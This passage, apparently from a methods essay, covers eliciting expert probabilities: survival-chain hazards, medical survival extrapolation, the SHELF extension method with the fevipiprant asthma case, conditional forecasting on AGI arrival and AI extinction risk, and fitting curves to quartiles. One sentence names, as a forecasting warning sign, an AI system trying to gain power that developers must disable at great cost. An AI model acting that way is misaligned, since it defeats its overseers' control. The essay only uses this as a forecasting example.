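Each link depends only on the integral of the hazard over its own period, so the average hazard in that period is minus the logarithm of the link, divided by the period's length. The forecaster's three links give 8.7%, 6.7% and 5.4% a year, so her yearly hazard falls as her expected wait grows. Dividing the 58% chance of arrival in the first decade by ten gives only 5.8% a year. This is too low because the hazard is the rate of arrival among cases where it hasn't happened yet, and there are fewer of those as the decade goes on.

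Doctors make a related mistake when they take a straight line on a chart of patient survival to mean a constant risk. Oakley, Ren and colleagues (2025) teach the difference with a simple example in *Technical Support Document 26*, which is guidance for NICE, the British institute that assesses whether treatments are worth their cost. Of 100 patients, 50 are alive after a year. If none is alive after two years, the survival curve is a straight line, but the risk has risen from 50% in the first year to 100% in the second. If 25 are alive after two years, the risk is constant. If more than 25 are alive, it is falling. The forecaster can likewise imagine 100 ways the future might go. The technology has not arrived by 2040 in 42 of them, by 2050 in 21, and by 2060 in 12.

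An analyst can also build a chain from a rule instead of asking for every link. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) explains a model by Tom Davidson that treats each year of AI research as a trial with an unknown chance of producing AGI. Each failure lowers the estimated chance for the next trial. In one example, the chance starts at 1 in 100 and falls to 1 in 200 after 100 failures. The links are 99/100, 100/101, 101/102 and so on. When we multiply them, almost everything cancels, leaving a 99/199, or about 50%, chance of no success in 100 trials. A fixed chance of 1 in 100 would leave only 37%. Davidson also varied how fast the estimate responds to failure. With a slower response, 100 failures lower the chance only to 1 in 110. His central estimate, made in 2021, was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036. It ignored how capable AI systems already were, a weakness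 he acknowledged. But once an analyst has chosen a rule for how the chance changes, the chain needs only two numbers, a starting chance and a speed of learning.

### Judging how long patients will live

Such judgements have a practical use in medicine. A trial of a new cancer drug may follow patients for a year or two, but whoever decides whether to pay for the drug wants to know about survival over decades. Statistical curves that fit the trial data equally well can give very different predictions for later years, so analysts ask doctors to estimate long-term survival.

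Unlike the forecaster, the doctors judge a proportion, the share of patients alive at five years, which somebody could eventually count. They are unsure of its true value, so they give a range. The arrival the forecaster is predicting happens once, and her 42% already fully expresses her uncertainty about whether it comes by 2040.

Cope, Ayers and colleagues (2019), in *Integrating expert opinion with clinical trial data to extrapolate long-term survival*, recruited seven specialists in childhood cancer and blood diseases, nearly all from the network of doctors running the trial. The trial had 18 months of data on tisagenlecleucel, a treatment made from a patient's own immune cells, in children and young adults whose leukaemia had returned or resisted other drugs. Each specialist saw the survival curve so far and then estimated what proportion of the patients would be alive at 2, 3, 4 and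 5 years, giving the highest plausible figure for each date, then the lowest, then the most likely. This borrows the Sheffield practice of starting with the extremes but ends with a most likely value instead of a median and quartiles.

Cope and colleagues then converted each specialist's proportions into a chance of dying in each interval among those alive at its start, beginning from the trial's own figure at 18 months. They added these chances to the ones observed in the trial and fitted a curve to both. Averaged over the seven specialists, the curve put survival at 67.5%, 61.1%, 57.2% and 54.9% at the four dates. The chances of surviving from each date to the next are therefore 0.91, 0.94 and 0.96, so the yearly risk of death falls from 9.5% to 4.0%, as we would expect if some of the patients are cured. The specialists' answers narrowed the uncertainty, but the 95% range at five years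 still ran from 24.5% to 80.5%.

Longer follow-up from the trial later showed 66% survival at 24 months, very close to the curve. The most optimistic of the seven specialists had been almost exactly right, and the others had guessed too low. This is encouraging, but it is a weak test because the specialists already had data up to 18 months, only six months earlier. It checks only the first link in the chain, and the specialists' opinions mattered most for the later ones.

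In *Structured expert elicitation to inform long-term survival extrapolations using alternative parametric distributions*, Ayers, Cope and colleagues (2022) asked six specialists about patients with multiple myeloma, a bone marrow cancer, who had received another cell therapy. About a year of follow-up was available, and the questions concerned survival at 3, 5 and 10 years. For each date, the specialists gave lower and upper plausible limits for the proportion alive, and then the most likely value. According to a review by Forsyth, Uttley and colleagues (2025), *Structured expert elicitation for long-term survival outcomes in health technology assessment*, they had to consider each later date in the light of their answers for the earlier ones, and name the time by which no patient would be alive. Their most likely values were between 25% and 35% for 3 years, between 5% and 20% for 5 years,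 and no more than 5% for 10 years.

The group then agreed on one set of figures, which Ayers and colleagues used in fitting the survival curve. They treated the limits as the 1st and 99th percentiles of a bell-shaped distribution centred on the curve's value at that date. A candidate curve became less probable the further it was from the specialists' most likely figure, and this effect was stronger when the limits were narrow. They fitted seven standard families of curve with and without the specialists' figures.

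| Time since treatment | Survival across the seven curves, trial data only | With the specialists' answers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 11% to 39% | 29% to 33% |
| 5 years | 0% to 25% | 5% to 17% |
| 10 years | 0% to 11% | 0% to 6% |

The curves agree more closely once the specialists' answers are included, but any set of confident answers would have this effect, whether right or wrong. The closer agreement therefore measures how much the answers constrain the curves and is only weak evidence that the answers are accurate.

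Neither study plainly asked for a link, such as "Of the patients alive at three years, what share will be alive at five?" Forsyth and colleagues found only six published studies, and four recent NICE appraisals of cancer drugs, that used a structured method for long-term survival, and most did not use conditional questions. The exceptions were the study by Ayers and colleagues and a kidney disease study by Willigers and colleagues. The kidney study asked for survival at 10 years, then for survival at 20 years supposing that the 10-year figure was 40%, and again supposing that it was 70%. This is the extension method, since the condition concerns the whole group of patients and not one survivor. To get a link, we divide the 20-year answer by the supposed 10-year figure. If an expert answered 20% and then 35% (invented figures), half of those alive at 10 years would survive to 20 in both cases,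 so learning the 10-year figure would not have changed the expert's view of the later risk.

Oakley and colleagues do consider asking directly about patients still alive when the trial ended, because this might avoid counting the trial data twice. Doctors who have seen the data use them when they judge survival at ten years, so an analyst who then combines that judgement with the same data counts the data twice. Oakley and colleagues doubt that the direct question fully avoids this, because the trial also provides information about the survivors. For example, if many patients died early and the survival curve then levelled off, those who remain are probably the healthier ones.

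A direct answer of this kind is easy to use in a survival model. The software package *survextrap* (2023) treats a judgement about one year as data from a small imaginary study. If the judged chance of surviving the year is about 72%, the analyst enters roughly 720 survivors out of 1,000 people alive at its start, which corresponds to a 95% range of about 70% to 75%. If the expert is less sure, the analyst enters a smaller study. With 100 people, the range would be roughly 63% to 80%.

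### Should there be more than one link?

Oakley and colleagues advise against asking about several dates by default. They argue that once a doctor has given a figure for one date, the next may reflect only a sense of what a smooth survival curve should look like, which a statistician could supply without the doctor. They prefer one careful judgement about a single date, along with a discussion of what might make the risk rise or fall afterwards: the ageing of the patients, the course of the disease and the way the treatment works. None of the studies and appraisals that Forsyth and colleagues reviewed appears to have discussed the trend in risk directly.

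The argument also applies to arrival dates, though not completely. Technology forecasters usually have no trial curve to extend, and a second link may reveal something new, such as a belief that funding will disappear if the 2030s end in disappointment. The interviewer can check whether it does by asking for the reason behind each link. If the forecaster's only reason for 0.58 is that it continues the pattern of 0.42 and 0.51, the third answer adds no information, and the analyst should not count it as separate evidence.

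### Choosing between the two procedures

Repeatedly halving the late end also produces a survival chain, but the interviewer fixes each conditional probability at 0.5 and the forecaster supplies the dates instead of the probabilities. Errors therefore build up as they do in the ordinary chain. If she puts each date slightly too early, leaving 55% of the remaining probability after it instead of 50%, three halvings leave 0.55³, or about 17%, of her probability after the third date, while the analyst records 12.5%.

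Both procedures take three questions in the examples here, but halving finds the bulk of the distribution wherever it lies, while the chain depends on which dates the interviewer chooses. The forecaster's answers for 2040, 2050 and 2060 don't show how the first 58% of her probability is spread. Oakley and colleagues prefer methods in which the expert supplies the values, partly for this reason. For many of its curves, their fitting software needs at least one cumulative probability below 40% and one above 60%. The forecaster's chain gives 58%, 79% and 88%, so it has none below 40%. A fourth question about 2035 would supply one, because she would answer 63% for no arrival, which makes the cumulative probability 37%.

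Oakley and colleagues know of no conclusive evidence that people do better with one kind of question than the other. Halving spares the forecaster from stating probabilities, but she has to find a date that splits a period into two equally likely parts, one of which may have no end. In the chain, she gives a percentage for a familiar round date, but from the second question on she has to imagine that a decade has passed without success and consider what she would have learned from it. Halving the late cases takes the same effort of imagination.

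The chain has a clear advantage when the event may never happen. Its questions don't need the phrase "supposing that it comes at all", because if the technology never comes, every date passes without it. If the forecaster gives a 10% chance to "never", her links become 0.48, 0.61 and 0.72 and continue towards 1, and their product levels off at 10%. If she answers the halving questions without assuming arrival, she gives 2039 for her median and 2054 and 2099 for the next two halvings of the late cases, but she has no date to give for the halving after that.

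An interviewer can also combine the two methods, using halving for the middle of the distribution and then asking one question about the tail, such as "If it has not come by 2048, what is the chance that it has still not come by 2100?" A forecaster who holds the curve used here and is certain that it will eventually come would say 11%. If she instead gave "never" a 10% chance, she would say 39%.

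## Asking under an assumption about the world

Every condition in the last two sections concerned the date itself. But a forecaster may find such questions hard because the date depends on something else she doesn't know. In that case, it helps to ask her about each possibility separately.

Suppose the 2030 forecaster comes to think that the date depends mainly on whether existing methods are good enough. She gives a probability of 0.6 that they are, and in that case her mean date for the technology is 2032, with a standard deviation (a measure of the typical distance from the mean) of 3 years. If new methods are needed, her mean date is 2055, with a standard deviation of 15 years. She is certain that the technology will come in either case.

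### Combining two scenarios

Her overall distribution is a mixture of the two. At every date, its cumulative probability is the weighted average of the cumulative probabilities in the two scenarios:

F(t) = 0.6 F₁(t) + 0.4 F₂(t)

Means combine in the same way, so her overall mean is 0.6 × 2032 + 0.4 × 2055 = 2041. Standard deviations do not. The weighted average of 3 and 15 is 7.8 years, which is much too small because it ignores the 23 years between the two means. The variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, takes account of both. With B for the scenario, it splits into two parts:

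Var(T) = E[Var(T | B)] + Var(E[T | B])

The first part is the average variance within a scenario, and the second is the variance of the scenario means around the overall mean:

Within: 0.6 × 3² + 0.4 × 15² = 95.4

Between: 0.6 × (2032 − 2041.2)² + 0.4 × (2055 − 2041.2)² = 127.0

They add up to 222.4, so the overall standard deviation is 14.9 years.

An interviewer who asks only for the probability of each scenario and the mean date in each can calculate only the second part of the variance, which gives a standard deviation of √127.0 = 11.3 years. This leaves out 43% of the variance, nearly all of it from the slow scenario, because it treats the forecaster as if she would know the date exactly once she knew the scenario. If there is time for only one more question, it should be about how uncertain she is about the date in the slow scenario.

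Averaging doesn't work for medians either. The analyst has to take the weighted average of the two scenarios' cumulative probabilities at each date and find where it reaches 50%. Suppose each scenario follows a gamma distribution with the forecaster's mean and standard deviation. The two medians are then late 2030 and early 2052, and their weighted average is 2039. The median of the mixture is late 2033, because by then the fast scenario alone accounts for almost half of her probability.

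The weights need as much care as the dates, because moving 10 percentage points of probability from one scenario to the other shifts the overall mean by 2.3 years. They also reflect only what she believes in 2030. On the same gamma curves, the chance of no arrival by 2040 is 3% in the fast scenario, 87% in the slow one, and 36% overall. If 2040 passes without an arrival, the probability of the fast scenario falls from 60% to about 5%, so the old weights would be badly wrong for any question that begins "if it has not come by 2040".

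### The extension method, step by step

Two sets of answers are enough when the assumption is either true or false. When the date depends on a quantity, such as a price, there are too many possible values to ask for a full distribution at each one. The extension method in SHELF, the Sheffield protocol, needs a full distribution at only one value and a median at a few others. Holzhauer and colleagues describe it for a target quantity X, which the expert wants to judge, and a conditioning quantity Y, on which X depends:

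1. Obtain a distribution for Y, either from the experts or from data.
2. Suppose that Y equals its median, and elicit a full distribution for X in the usual way.
3. Ask for the median of X, and nothing more, at several other values of Y. These are typically the 5th and 95th percentiles of Y, followed by its quartiles.
4. Draw a line through these medians. This median function, m(y), gives a median of X for any value of Y.
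5. Choose a rule for how the spread of X changes as its median moves.
6. Draw a random value of Y, then a random value of X given that Y, and repeat this thousands of times. The values of X form its overall distribution.

The SHELF software, by Oakley, includes a small numerical example that isn't about any particular subject. To make it concrete, let Y be the cost, in billions of dollars, of a prototype that engineers must build first, and let X be the wait for the technology, in years from 2030. The median of Y is 7, and its quartiles are about 5 and 9.5. If Y is 7, the expert gives a median wait of 9 years, with quartiles of 5.5 and 14. The expert also gives the other medians in the second column below. The last two columns are based on two different rules for the spread.

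| Cost of prototype | Median wait | Quartiles if the curve stretches with the median | Quartiles if the curve only shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1.2 and 3.1 | −1.5 and 7 |
| 5 | 6.5 | 4.0 and 10.1 | 3 and 11.5 |
| 7 | 9 | 5.5 and 14 | 5.5 and 14 |
| 9.5 | 13 | 7.9 and 20.2 | 9.5 and 18 |
| 13.5 | 20 | 12.2 and 31.1 | 16.5 and 25 |

Under the second rule, the technology has more than a one-in-four chance of arriving before 2030 given a cheap prototype, even though it cannot arrive that early. Stretching the curve suits quantities that cannot be negative. The software's third rule is for proportions and keeps them between 0 and 1.

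With the stretching rule, the overall distribution of the wait has a median of about 8.5 years and quartiles of roughly 4.5 and 15.5 years. It is wider than the distribution at a cost of 7 because it includes the uncertainty about the cost. An analyst who stopped after the second step would keep the uncertainty within a case but lose the differences between cases, the opposite of the mistake in the two-scenario example.

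Holzhauer and colleagues recommend the method when the experts see a natural causal link from Y to X and would find X easier to judge if they knew Y. When neither quantity comes first, they prefer to elicit the two distributions separately and then ask for the probability that both quantities lie on the same side of their medians. An analyst can convert this probability into a correlation, then use a formula called a copula to build a joint distribution.

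### An asthma drug

Novartis tried out the extension method on fevipiprant, an asthma tablet. In mid-2019 the company had almost finished collecting data in two large trials, LUSTER-1 and LUSTER-2. This was a good time for a test because nobody knew the results yet and the experts would not have to wait long for them.

The trials' main outcome was the rate of moderate-to-severe asthma attacks, which none of the earlier, smaller trials had assessed. One of them, with 61 patients, had instead counted eosinophils, a type of white blood cell involved in inflammation, in the mucus that patients coughed up. Compared with a placebo, fevipiprant had reduced the count by a factor of 3.5 (95% interval 1.7 to 7.0), or 71%. The count served as a surrogate, or stand-in, for the rate of attacks. A statistical analysis combined this result with a benchmark from past drug projects to produce the distribution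 for Y, which had a median reduction of 66% and an 80% interval from 52% to 76%.

Five Novartis employees, two of whom worked on fevipiprant, then met with a facilitator for four hours. They had received a dossier that included 22 trials of other asthma drugs, showing how much each drug reduced eosinophils and attacks. The facilitator rounded the median to 65% to make it easier to remember, and asked what reduction in attacks the employees would expect from a drug that reduced eosinophils by that much.

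Each expert wrote down a plausible range, a median and tertiles, then compared and discussed them with the others. They agreed that an impartial observer would give a 30% chance that attacks would fall by less than 25%, a 50% chance that they would fall by less than 35%, and a 30% chance that they would fall by more than 40%. The analysts fitted a curve to these three probabilities, which gave a median of 33.4% and a 90% interval from 11.9% to 55.8%. The median is slightly below the agreed 35% because no curve of the chosen family passes through all three points, but the experts accepted it.

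The experts next gave median reductions in attacks for eosinophil reductions of 50%, 75%, 60% and 70%, in that order. The facilitator alternated between low and high values so that they would think about each one afresh. They also agreed that a drug that reduced eosinophils by any amount in this range could not increase attacks, so the analysts used the stretching rule. This made the experts' distribution narrower at 50% and wider at 75%, and they confirmed that it matched their beliefs. The values of 50% and 75% were close to the 10th and 90th percentiles of Y, so in about a fifth of the simulated cases the analysts were using the median function outside the range the experts had judged.

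To win approval, the drug also had to improve lung function, which the trials measured as the volume of air a patient can blow out in one second. The experts judged this effect without a surrogate. For the copula, they also had to judge how the two effects were related, and they found it hard to say how likely both were to fall on the same side of their medians. The facilitator reworded this as a conditional question, asking how likely one effect was to be above its median if the other was above its own. The experts settled on a probability of 0.7.

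Novartis wanted a 40% reduction in attacks and a 120-millilitre improvement in lung function. Simulated trials based on the experts' judgements, with allowances for safety problems and refusal by regulators, gave a 4% chance of approval with both targets met. The chance rose to 41% with a target of a 30% reduction in attacks and no target for lung function.

The EU Clinical Trials Register's *Clinical Trial Results* (2020) gives the outcome of LUSTER-1. *Efficacy and Safety of Fevipiprant in Asthma* (Jahangir, Sattar and colleagues, 2022) gives the outcomes of both trials and combines them. The figures are for patients with high blood eosinophil counts, the group the experts had considered.

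| Trial | Daily dose | Change in attack rate compared with placebo | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| LUSTER-1 | 150 mg | +4% | −23% to +41% |
| LUSTER-1 | 450 mg | −17% | −39% to +14% |
| LUSTER-2 | 150 mg | −31% | −50% to −4% |
| LUSTER-2 | 450 mg | −28% | −48% to +1% |
| Both | 150 mg | −14% | −31% to +8% |
| Both | 450 mg | −23% | −39% to −3% |

The only single-trial interval that excludes zero is for the lower dose in LUSTER-2, and that result was no longer statistically significant after the trial's correction for testing several hypotheses. Across all the drug's trials, Jahangir and colleagues found an average improvement in lung function of 41 millilitres, about a third of the target. Novartis did not apply for approval of the drug for asthma.

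Holzhauer and colleagues consider the experts' judgements closely in line with these results, though they warn against making much of one example. The combined reduction in attacks at the higher dose was 23%. The experts' curve for a 65% reduction in eosinophils gave about a 24% chance of a reduction in attacks of 23% or less, so the result was below their median but well within their range. But their 90% interval was wide enough to include anything from a weak drug to a very good one. Holzhauer and colleagues also write that the trial intervals essentially exclude Novartis's targets, but both LUSTER-2 intervals for attacks include a 40% reduction.

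The forecast of 4% provides little evidence about the extension method, even though it looks more impressive, because much of it came from lung function, which the experts had judged directly. Attack rates alone also cannot show whether the conditional judgements were right, because a weak result could mean either that the drug reduced eosinophils less than expected or that reducing them prevents fewer attacks than expected. The experts never gave a distribution for attacks without using the surrogate, so we cannot tell whether the extra steps improved their forecast.

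### Supposing that it comes at all

The condition of arrival also divides the future into two cases, but only one of them has a date. Let a be the probability of arrival before some horizon, and G(t) the cumulative probability by time t given that it arrives before the horizon. The unconditional probability is then

F(t) = a × G(t)

The Forecasting Research Institute's AGI survey, conducted in April and May 2026, supplies both parts. The experts gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, they gave a median year of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. A person who held all of these views would have the following unconditional probabilities.

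| Year | Given agreement before 2100 | Unconditional |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

Her unconditional median is the year when 0.8 × G(t) = 0.5, which means G(t) = 62.5%. This is halfway between her answers of 50% for 2050 and 75% for 2065, so linear interpolation gives about 2057. The true date is probably a little earlier, because her probability seems to be more spread out in later years, with the second quarter covering 11 years and the third covering 15. Her median is therefore about seven years later if she stops assuming that it will happen this century.

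The shift depends heavily on a. If she gave 95% instead of 80%, she would need the 53% point of the conditional curve, which is less than two years after 2050. If she gave 60%, she would need the 83% point, which is later than 2065. How the remaining probability divides between the next century and "never" does not affect the median.

If 2050 passes without agreement, 60 of her percentage points remain, and 40 of those are for agreement between 2050 and 2100. Her probability of agreement this century should therefore fall from 80% to 67% (40/60).

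These calculations are valid for one person, but the survey's figures are medians over a panel. The expert with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other, and the median of a product can differ from the product of the medians. The table shows two imaginary panels of three experts. In both, the median chance of agreement before 2100 is 80%, and the median chance of agreement by 2050, given agreement before 2100, is 50%.

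| | Before 2100 | Panel A: by 2050, given that | Panel A: unconditional | Panel B: by 2050, given that | Panel B: unconditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 50% | 50% | 25% | 20% | 10% |
| Second expert | 80% | 20% | 16% | 90% | 72% |
| Third expert | 95% | 90% | 86% | 50% | 48% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 25% | 50% | 48% |

Multiplying the medians gives 40% for both panels, but the median expert puts the chance of agreement by 2050 at 25% in panel A and 48% in panel B. An analyst with the individual answers can avoid this error by multiplying each expert's answers together before taking the median. An analyst with only the published medians can treat 40% as the view of an imaginary expert, but not as the view of the panel.

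The condition in this survey is also narrower than "AGI arrives". It requires most of the panel to agree that a commercially available system meets a demanding definition, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Such agreement could come years after the arrival of a system that some people would call AGI.

### Choosing the assumption

A forecaster could divide the future by almost any assumption, and most would not help her. Knowing which of the two scenarios holds would, on average, remove 57% of the variance in her arrival date, which is the share that lies between the scenarios. A similar measure exists for yes-or-no questions. It uses entropy, which is 1 when someone gives an event a 50% chance and 0 when they are certain:

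H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Let U be the event that she ultimately wants to forecast and C the condition. The mutual information between them is the average fall in entropy from learning whether C is true:

I = H(P(U)) − P(C) H(P(U | C)) − P(not C) H(P(U | not C))

In the earlier example from forecasting practice, an expert gave a related statement a 25% chance of being true. She gave the main statement a 40% chance if the related one was true and 4% if it was false, which implied 13% overall. The entropy of 13% is 0.557, and the average entropy after learning whether the related statement is true is 0.424, so learning this removes 24% of the uncertainty. Now suppose some other event would raise her forecast to 90% but has only a 1% chance of happening. If her overall forecast is still 13%, learning whether that event happens removes only 4% of the uncertainty, because the event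 is so unlikely, even though it would change her forecast much more.

The essay *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* ranks assumptions by mutual information. It compares the conditional answers with the forecaster's first estimate, even if those answers contradict it, on the grounds that an assumption that changed her mind must be informative. But this can give an irrelevant condition a positive score, for example if she first said 10% and then carelessly said 13% both with and without the condition. The essay also excludes conditions whose definition overlaps with that of the main event. For example, "if a working version is on sale in 2039" would score very well as a condition for arrival by 2040, but it only restates the question.

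In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested whether interviews with experts can produce good conditions. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, generalists with excellent forecasting records. The interviews lasted about an hour, and participants learned the method in about ten minutes. Each participant first estimated the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100, then named events that were at least 10% likely and would change this estimate considerably. By default, the interviewers asked for a chain of events at three successive dates, each of which would make extinction more likely.

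The research team turned these events into 75 forecasting questions, adjusting the thresholds so that neither answer was nearly certain and each question could be informative. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how likely they would consider extinction if the event did or didn't happen. For comparison, they did the same for ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites.

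Nine of the 13 interview questions in the comparison scored higher than all ten from the websites. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the website questions (p = 0.025). Among those due to resolve between 2050 and 2070, they were eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant. The best question asked whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and the response would be ineffective. The superforecasters expected its answer to remove 6.3% of their uncertainty about extinction, compared with 0.3% for the best question from the websites.

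The interviews clearly produced conditions more relevant to extinction than popular forecasting questions were, but the comparison was easy because people forecast popular questions out of interest, not as clues to extinction. Only eight people supplied the ratings, and they spent at most a minute on each question, often with very small probabilities. The scores also depend on how the raters expect to change their minds, and they may react differently when they learn the answers. The answers due in 2030 will allow a first check. An informative assumption may still not make a forecast more accurate, and the study did not test whether it does.

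The ratings also differed between groups. Superforecasters learned most from questions about concrete harms, while the experts also valued questions about whether developers had gotten AI systems to follow human intentions. These samples were small, but an interviewer should probably let each forecaster choose her own assumptions instead of giving everyone the same list. The full procedure is expensive, and McCaslin and colleagues suggest turning only one or two events from each interview into questions. Language models might help by writing conditions. At a small forecasting event in 2023, participants who didn't know the source of each condition rated those from a specially trained GPT-3.5 as more informative, on average, than those written by people. The essay reporting this calls for a more rigorous test.

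### Learning that something is true and making it true

An assumption can be evidence about an outcome without causing it. The forecaster in the earlier example put the chance of arrival by 2040 at 80% with heavy public funding and 40% without it. Some of that difference may arise because governments fund technologies with promising early results, and promising results make arrival more likely in any case. A government's decision to fund the work might therefore raise the chance by less than 40 percentage points.

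Suppose she thinks the early results are equally likely to turn out promising or poor. Heavy funding follows 80% of the time if they are promising and 20% of the time if they are poor. She gives these chances of arrival by 2040:

| | With heavy funding | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Promising results | 90% | 40% |
| Poor results | 40% | 40% |

If she learns that heavy funding has happened, the chance that the results were promising rises from 50% to 80%. Her chance of arrival is then 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80%. Without heavy funding it is 40%, and both figures match the answers she gave.

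Now suppose a government commits itself to heavy funding before anyone has seen the results. The commitment is not evidence about them, so the chance that they are promising stays at 50%, and her probability of arrival is 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 40% = 65%. The decision itself accounts for 25 of the 40 percentage points, and the other 15 came from treating the funding as evidence about the results.

To calculate the forecaster's overall probability of arrival, the analyst needs the first kind of answer, which gives 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 40% = 60%. With the same weights, the second kind, in which she answers as though somebody had imposed the funding, gives 0.5 × 65% + 0.5 × 40% = 52.5%, which is wrong. A government deciding whether to fund the work needs the second kind.

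McCaslin and colleagues did not require the links in their trees to be causal, and their interviewers did not ask whether they were. Their scores therefore indicate which events to watch for, but not which to encourage or prevent. For example, one of their warning signs is that developers have to disable an AI system at great expense after it has tried to gain power. News of this would be alarming, but forbidding developers to disable such systems would not make anyone safer.

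In the asthma case, the experts were told to assume that an anti-inflammatory drug had reduced the eosinophil count, so they had to judge an intervention. Patients whose counts are low for other reasons may have fewer attacks, but that doesn't show what a drug would do. Even evidence from one drug may not apply to another that works differently, so the analysts collected trials of several kinds of drug before relying on the relationship between counts and attacks.

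An interviewer can word a question to show whether the forecaster should consider why the assumed event happened. The forecaster should do so if the question begins "Suppose you learn in 2035 that governments have funded this heavily", but not if it begins "Suppose governments commit themselves now to heavy funding, whatever the early results". A bare "if funding is heavy" could mean either, and even clear wording only helps if the forecaster keeps the assumption in mind as she answers.

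## Fitting a curve to a few answers

We again assume the forecaster is certain the technology will come. Her answers to the three halving questions are 3.0, 7.8 and 17.6 years after 2030. These answers put a quarter of her probability in each of four stretches of time, but they don't determine how it is spread within a stretch. Many curves pass through all three points, so an analyst who wants her probability for 2090 has to choose one or do without a curve.

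### Bounds without a curve

Without a curve, the analyst can still give limits. The chance of no arrival by 2040 must be between 25% and 50%, because 2040 lies between her median and her upper quartile. Her 95% point, the wait by which she gives a 95% chance of arrival, could be anything above 17.6 years. Her mean wait is at least 0.25 × (0 + 3.0 + 7.8 + 17.6) = 7.1 years, the value if every arrival came at the start of its stretch. The mean has no upper limit unless she names a latest possible date. If that date is 2100, her mean wait is at most 0.25 × (3.0 + 7.8 + 17.6 + 70) = 24.6 years.

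If she agrees to the mild assumption that arrival is no more likely in any year than in the year before, some of these limits narrow considerably. Her survival curve then never gets steeper, so between two answers it cannot rise above the straight line joining them, and after the later answer it cannot fall below the extension of that line. The chance of no arrival by 2040 must be between 39% and 44%. The 95% point must be at least 25 years, but it still has no upper limit.

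### Three ways to draw a curve

The analyst usually chooses a standard family of distributions, such as the lognormal or the gamma, with two or three adjustable numbers called parameters, and sets these so that the curve comes as close as possible to the answers. Oakley and O'Hagan (2007) object that this forces the expert's beliefs to fit the chosen family and ignores the many other distributions that would fit the same answers.

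Interpolation makes the curve pass through every answer. One method writes the wait as a weighted sum of fixed functions of the probability. Each answer gives one linear equation for the weights, so three answers are enough to find three weights. *Nonparametric estimation of utility functions* (2018) gives the general formula for these quantile-parameterized distributions and warns that the results depend entirely on which functions the analyst chooses.

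Maximum entropy is meant to add as little as possible to the forecaster's answers. Among all densities f that agree with them, the analyst picks the one with the largest entropy, −∫ f(t) ln f(t) dt, which measures how evenly the probability is spread. If she gave only her quartiles, the density is flat within each of the four stretches they mark off. But the last stretch has no end, and spreading its 25% over a longer period always increases the entropy, so no solution exists until the analyst sets a latest date. If that date is 2100, the 95% point is 17.6 + 0.8 × 52.4 = 59.5 years, and if it is 2130, the 95% point is 83.5 years. Her yearly probability also drops abruptly at 17.6 years, from 2.6% to 0.5% with the 2100 limit, only because the interviewer happened to ask about quartiles.

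The analyst can replace the latest date with the forecaster's mean wait of 15 years. The probability then declines exponentially within each stretch, at the same rate in all four, and the 95% point is 55 years. Maximum entropy therefore depends on the analyst's choices, but those choices are in the list of constraints, where other people can see them.

### The same quartiles with different tails

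To see how much the choice matters, take two common families and match each to her outer quartiles, 3.0 and 17.6 years.

The Weibull survival function is S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)ᵏ), so (t/λ)ᵏ = −ln S(t). At the two quartiles this gives

(3.0/λ)ᵏ = −ln 0.75 = 0.288 and (17.6/λ)ᵏ = −ln 0.25 = 1.386

Dividing the second equation by the first gives 5.87ᵏ = 4.82, so k = ln 4.82 / ln 5.87 = 0.889, and then λ = 12.2. The 95% point is 12.2 × (−ln 0.05)^(1/0.889) = 42 years.

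If the wait is lognormal, its logarithm follows a normal distribution, whose quartiles are 0.674 standard deviations either side of its mean. The quartiles of the wait, 3.0 and 17.6 years, have logarithms 1.099 and 2.868, so the mean is 1.983 and the standard deviation is (2.868 − 1.099)/(2 × 0.674) = 1.312. The 95% point is 1.645 standard deviations above the mean, at exp(1.983 + 1.645 × 1.312) = 63 years.

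Her answers actually came from the curve with growing waits, S(t) = [15/(15 + 0.5t)]³, which falls to 5% after 51 years. The Weibull fit therefore reaches 5% nine years too early, and the lognormal fit reaches it 12 years too late.

Neither fit used her median of 7.8 years, but it would hardly have helped the analyst choose between them. The Weibull median is 8.1 years and the lognormal median is 7.3, and few people could say which was wrong.

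An analyst could insist on matching all three answers. *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (2023) does this with the shifted log-logistic distribution, which can lean either way or be symmetrical. With her quartiles, its formula for the wait at probability p becomes

t = 7.8 + 9.41 × [(p/(1 − p))^0.65 − 1]

This gives 62 years for p = 0.95. It also puts 6% of her probability before 2030, because nothing in the formula keeps the wait positive. The metalog, a quantile-parameterized distribution, avoids this if the weighted sum describes the logarithm of the wait. With L = ln[p/(1 − p)], her answers give

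ln t = 2.054 + 0.805L − 0.258(p − 0.5)L

and a 95% point of 59 years.

| Curve | Answers matched | Median | 95% point | 99% point | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weibull | Outer quartiles | 8.1 | 42 | 68 | 12.9 |
| Curve behind the answers | All three | 7.8 | 51 | 109 | 15.0 |
| Metalog | All three | 7.8 | 59 | 176 | 19.8 |
| Shifted log-logistic | All three | 7.8 | 62 | 185 | 19.9 |
| Lognormal | Outer quartiles | 7.3 | 63 | 154 | 17.2 |

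Three of these curves match everything she said, and their 99% points differ by 76 years. Within the range of her answers, the choice of curve hardly matters. The chance of no arrival by 2040 is 43% on the Weibull curve and 40% on the lognormal, and by 2050 the two differ by only a percentage point. But by 2090 the Weibull chance is 1.6% and the lognormal chance is 5.4%, and by 2130 the lognormal chance is about 15 times the Weibull one.

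The fitted means range from 12.9 to 19.9 years. The curve behind her answers has a mean of 15 years, and the latest quarter of arrivals contributes 10.4 of those years. An analyst who needs her mean should therefore ask her for it, or for the conditional means that determine it, rather than read it off a curve fitted to quartiles.

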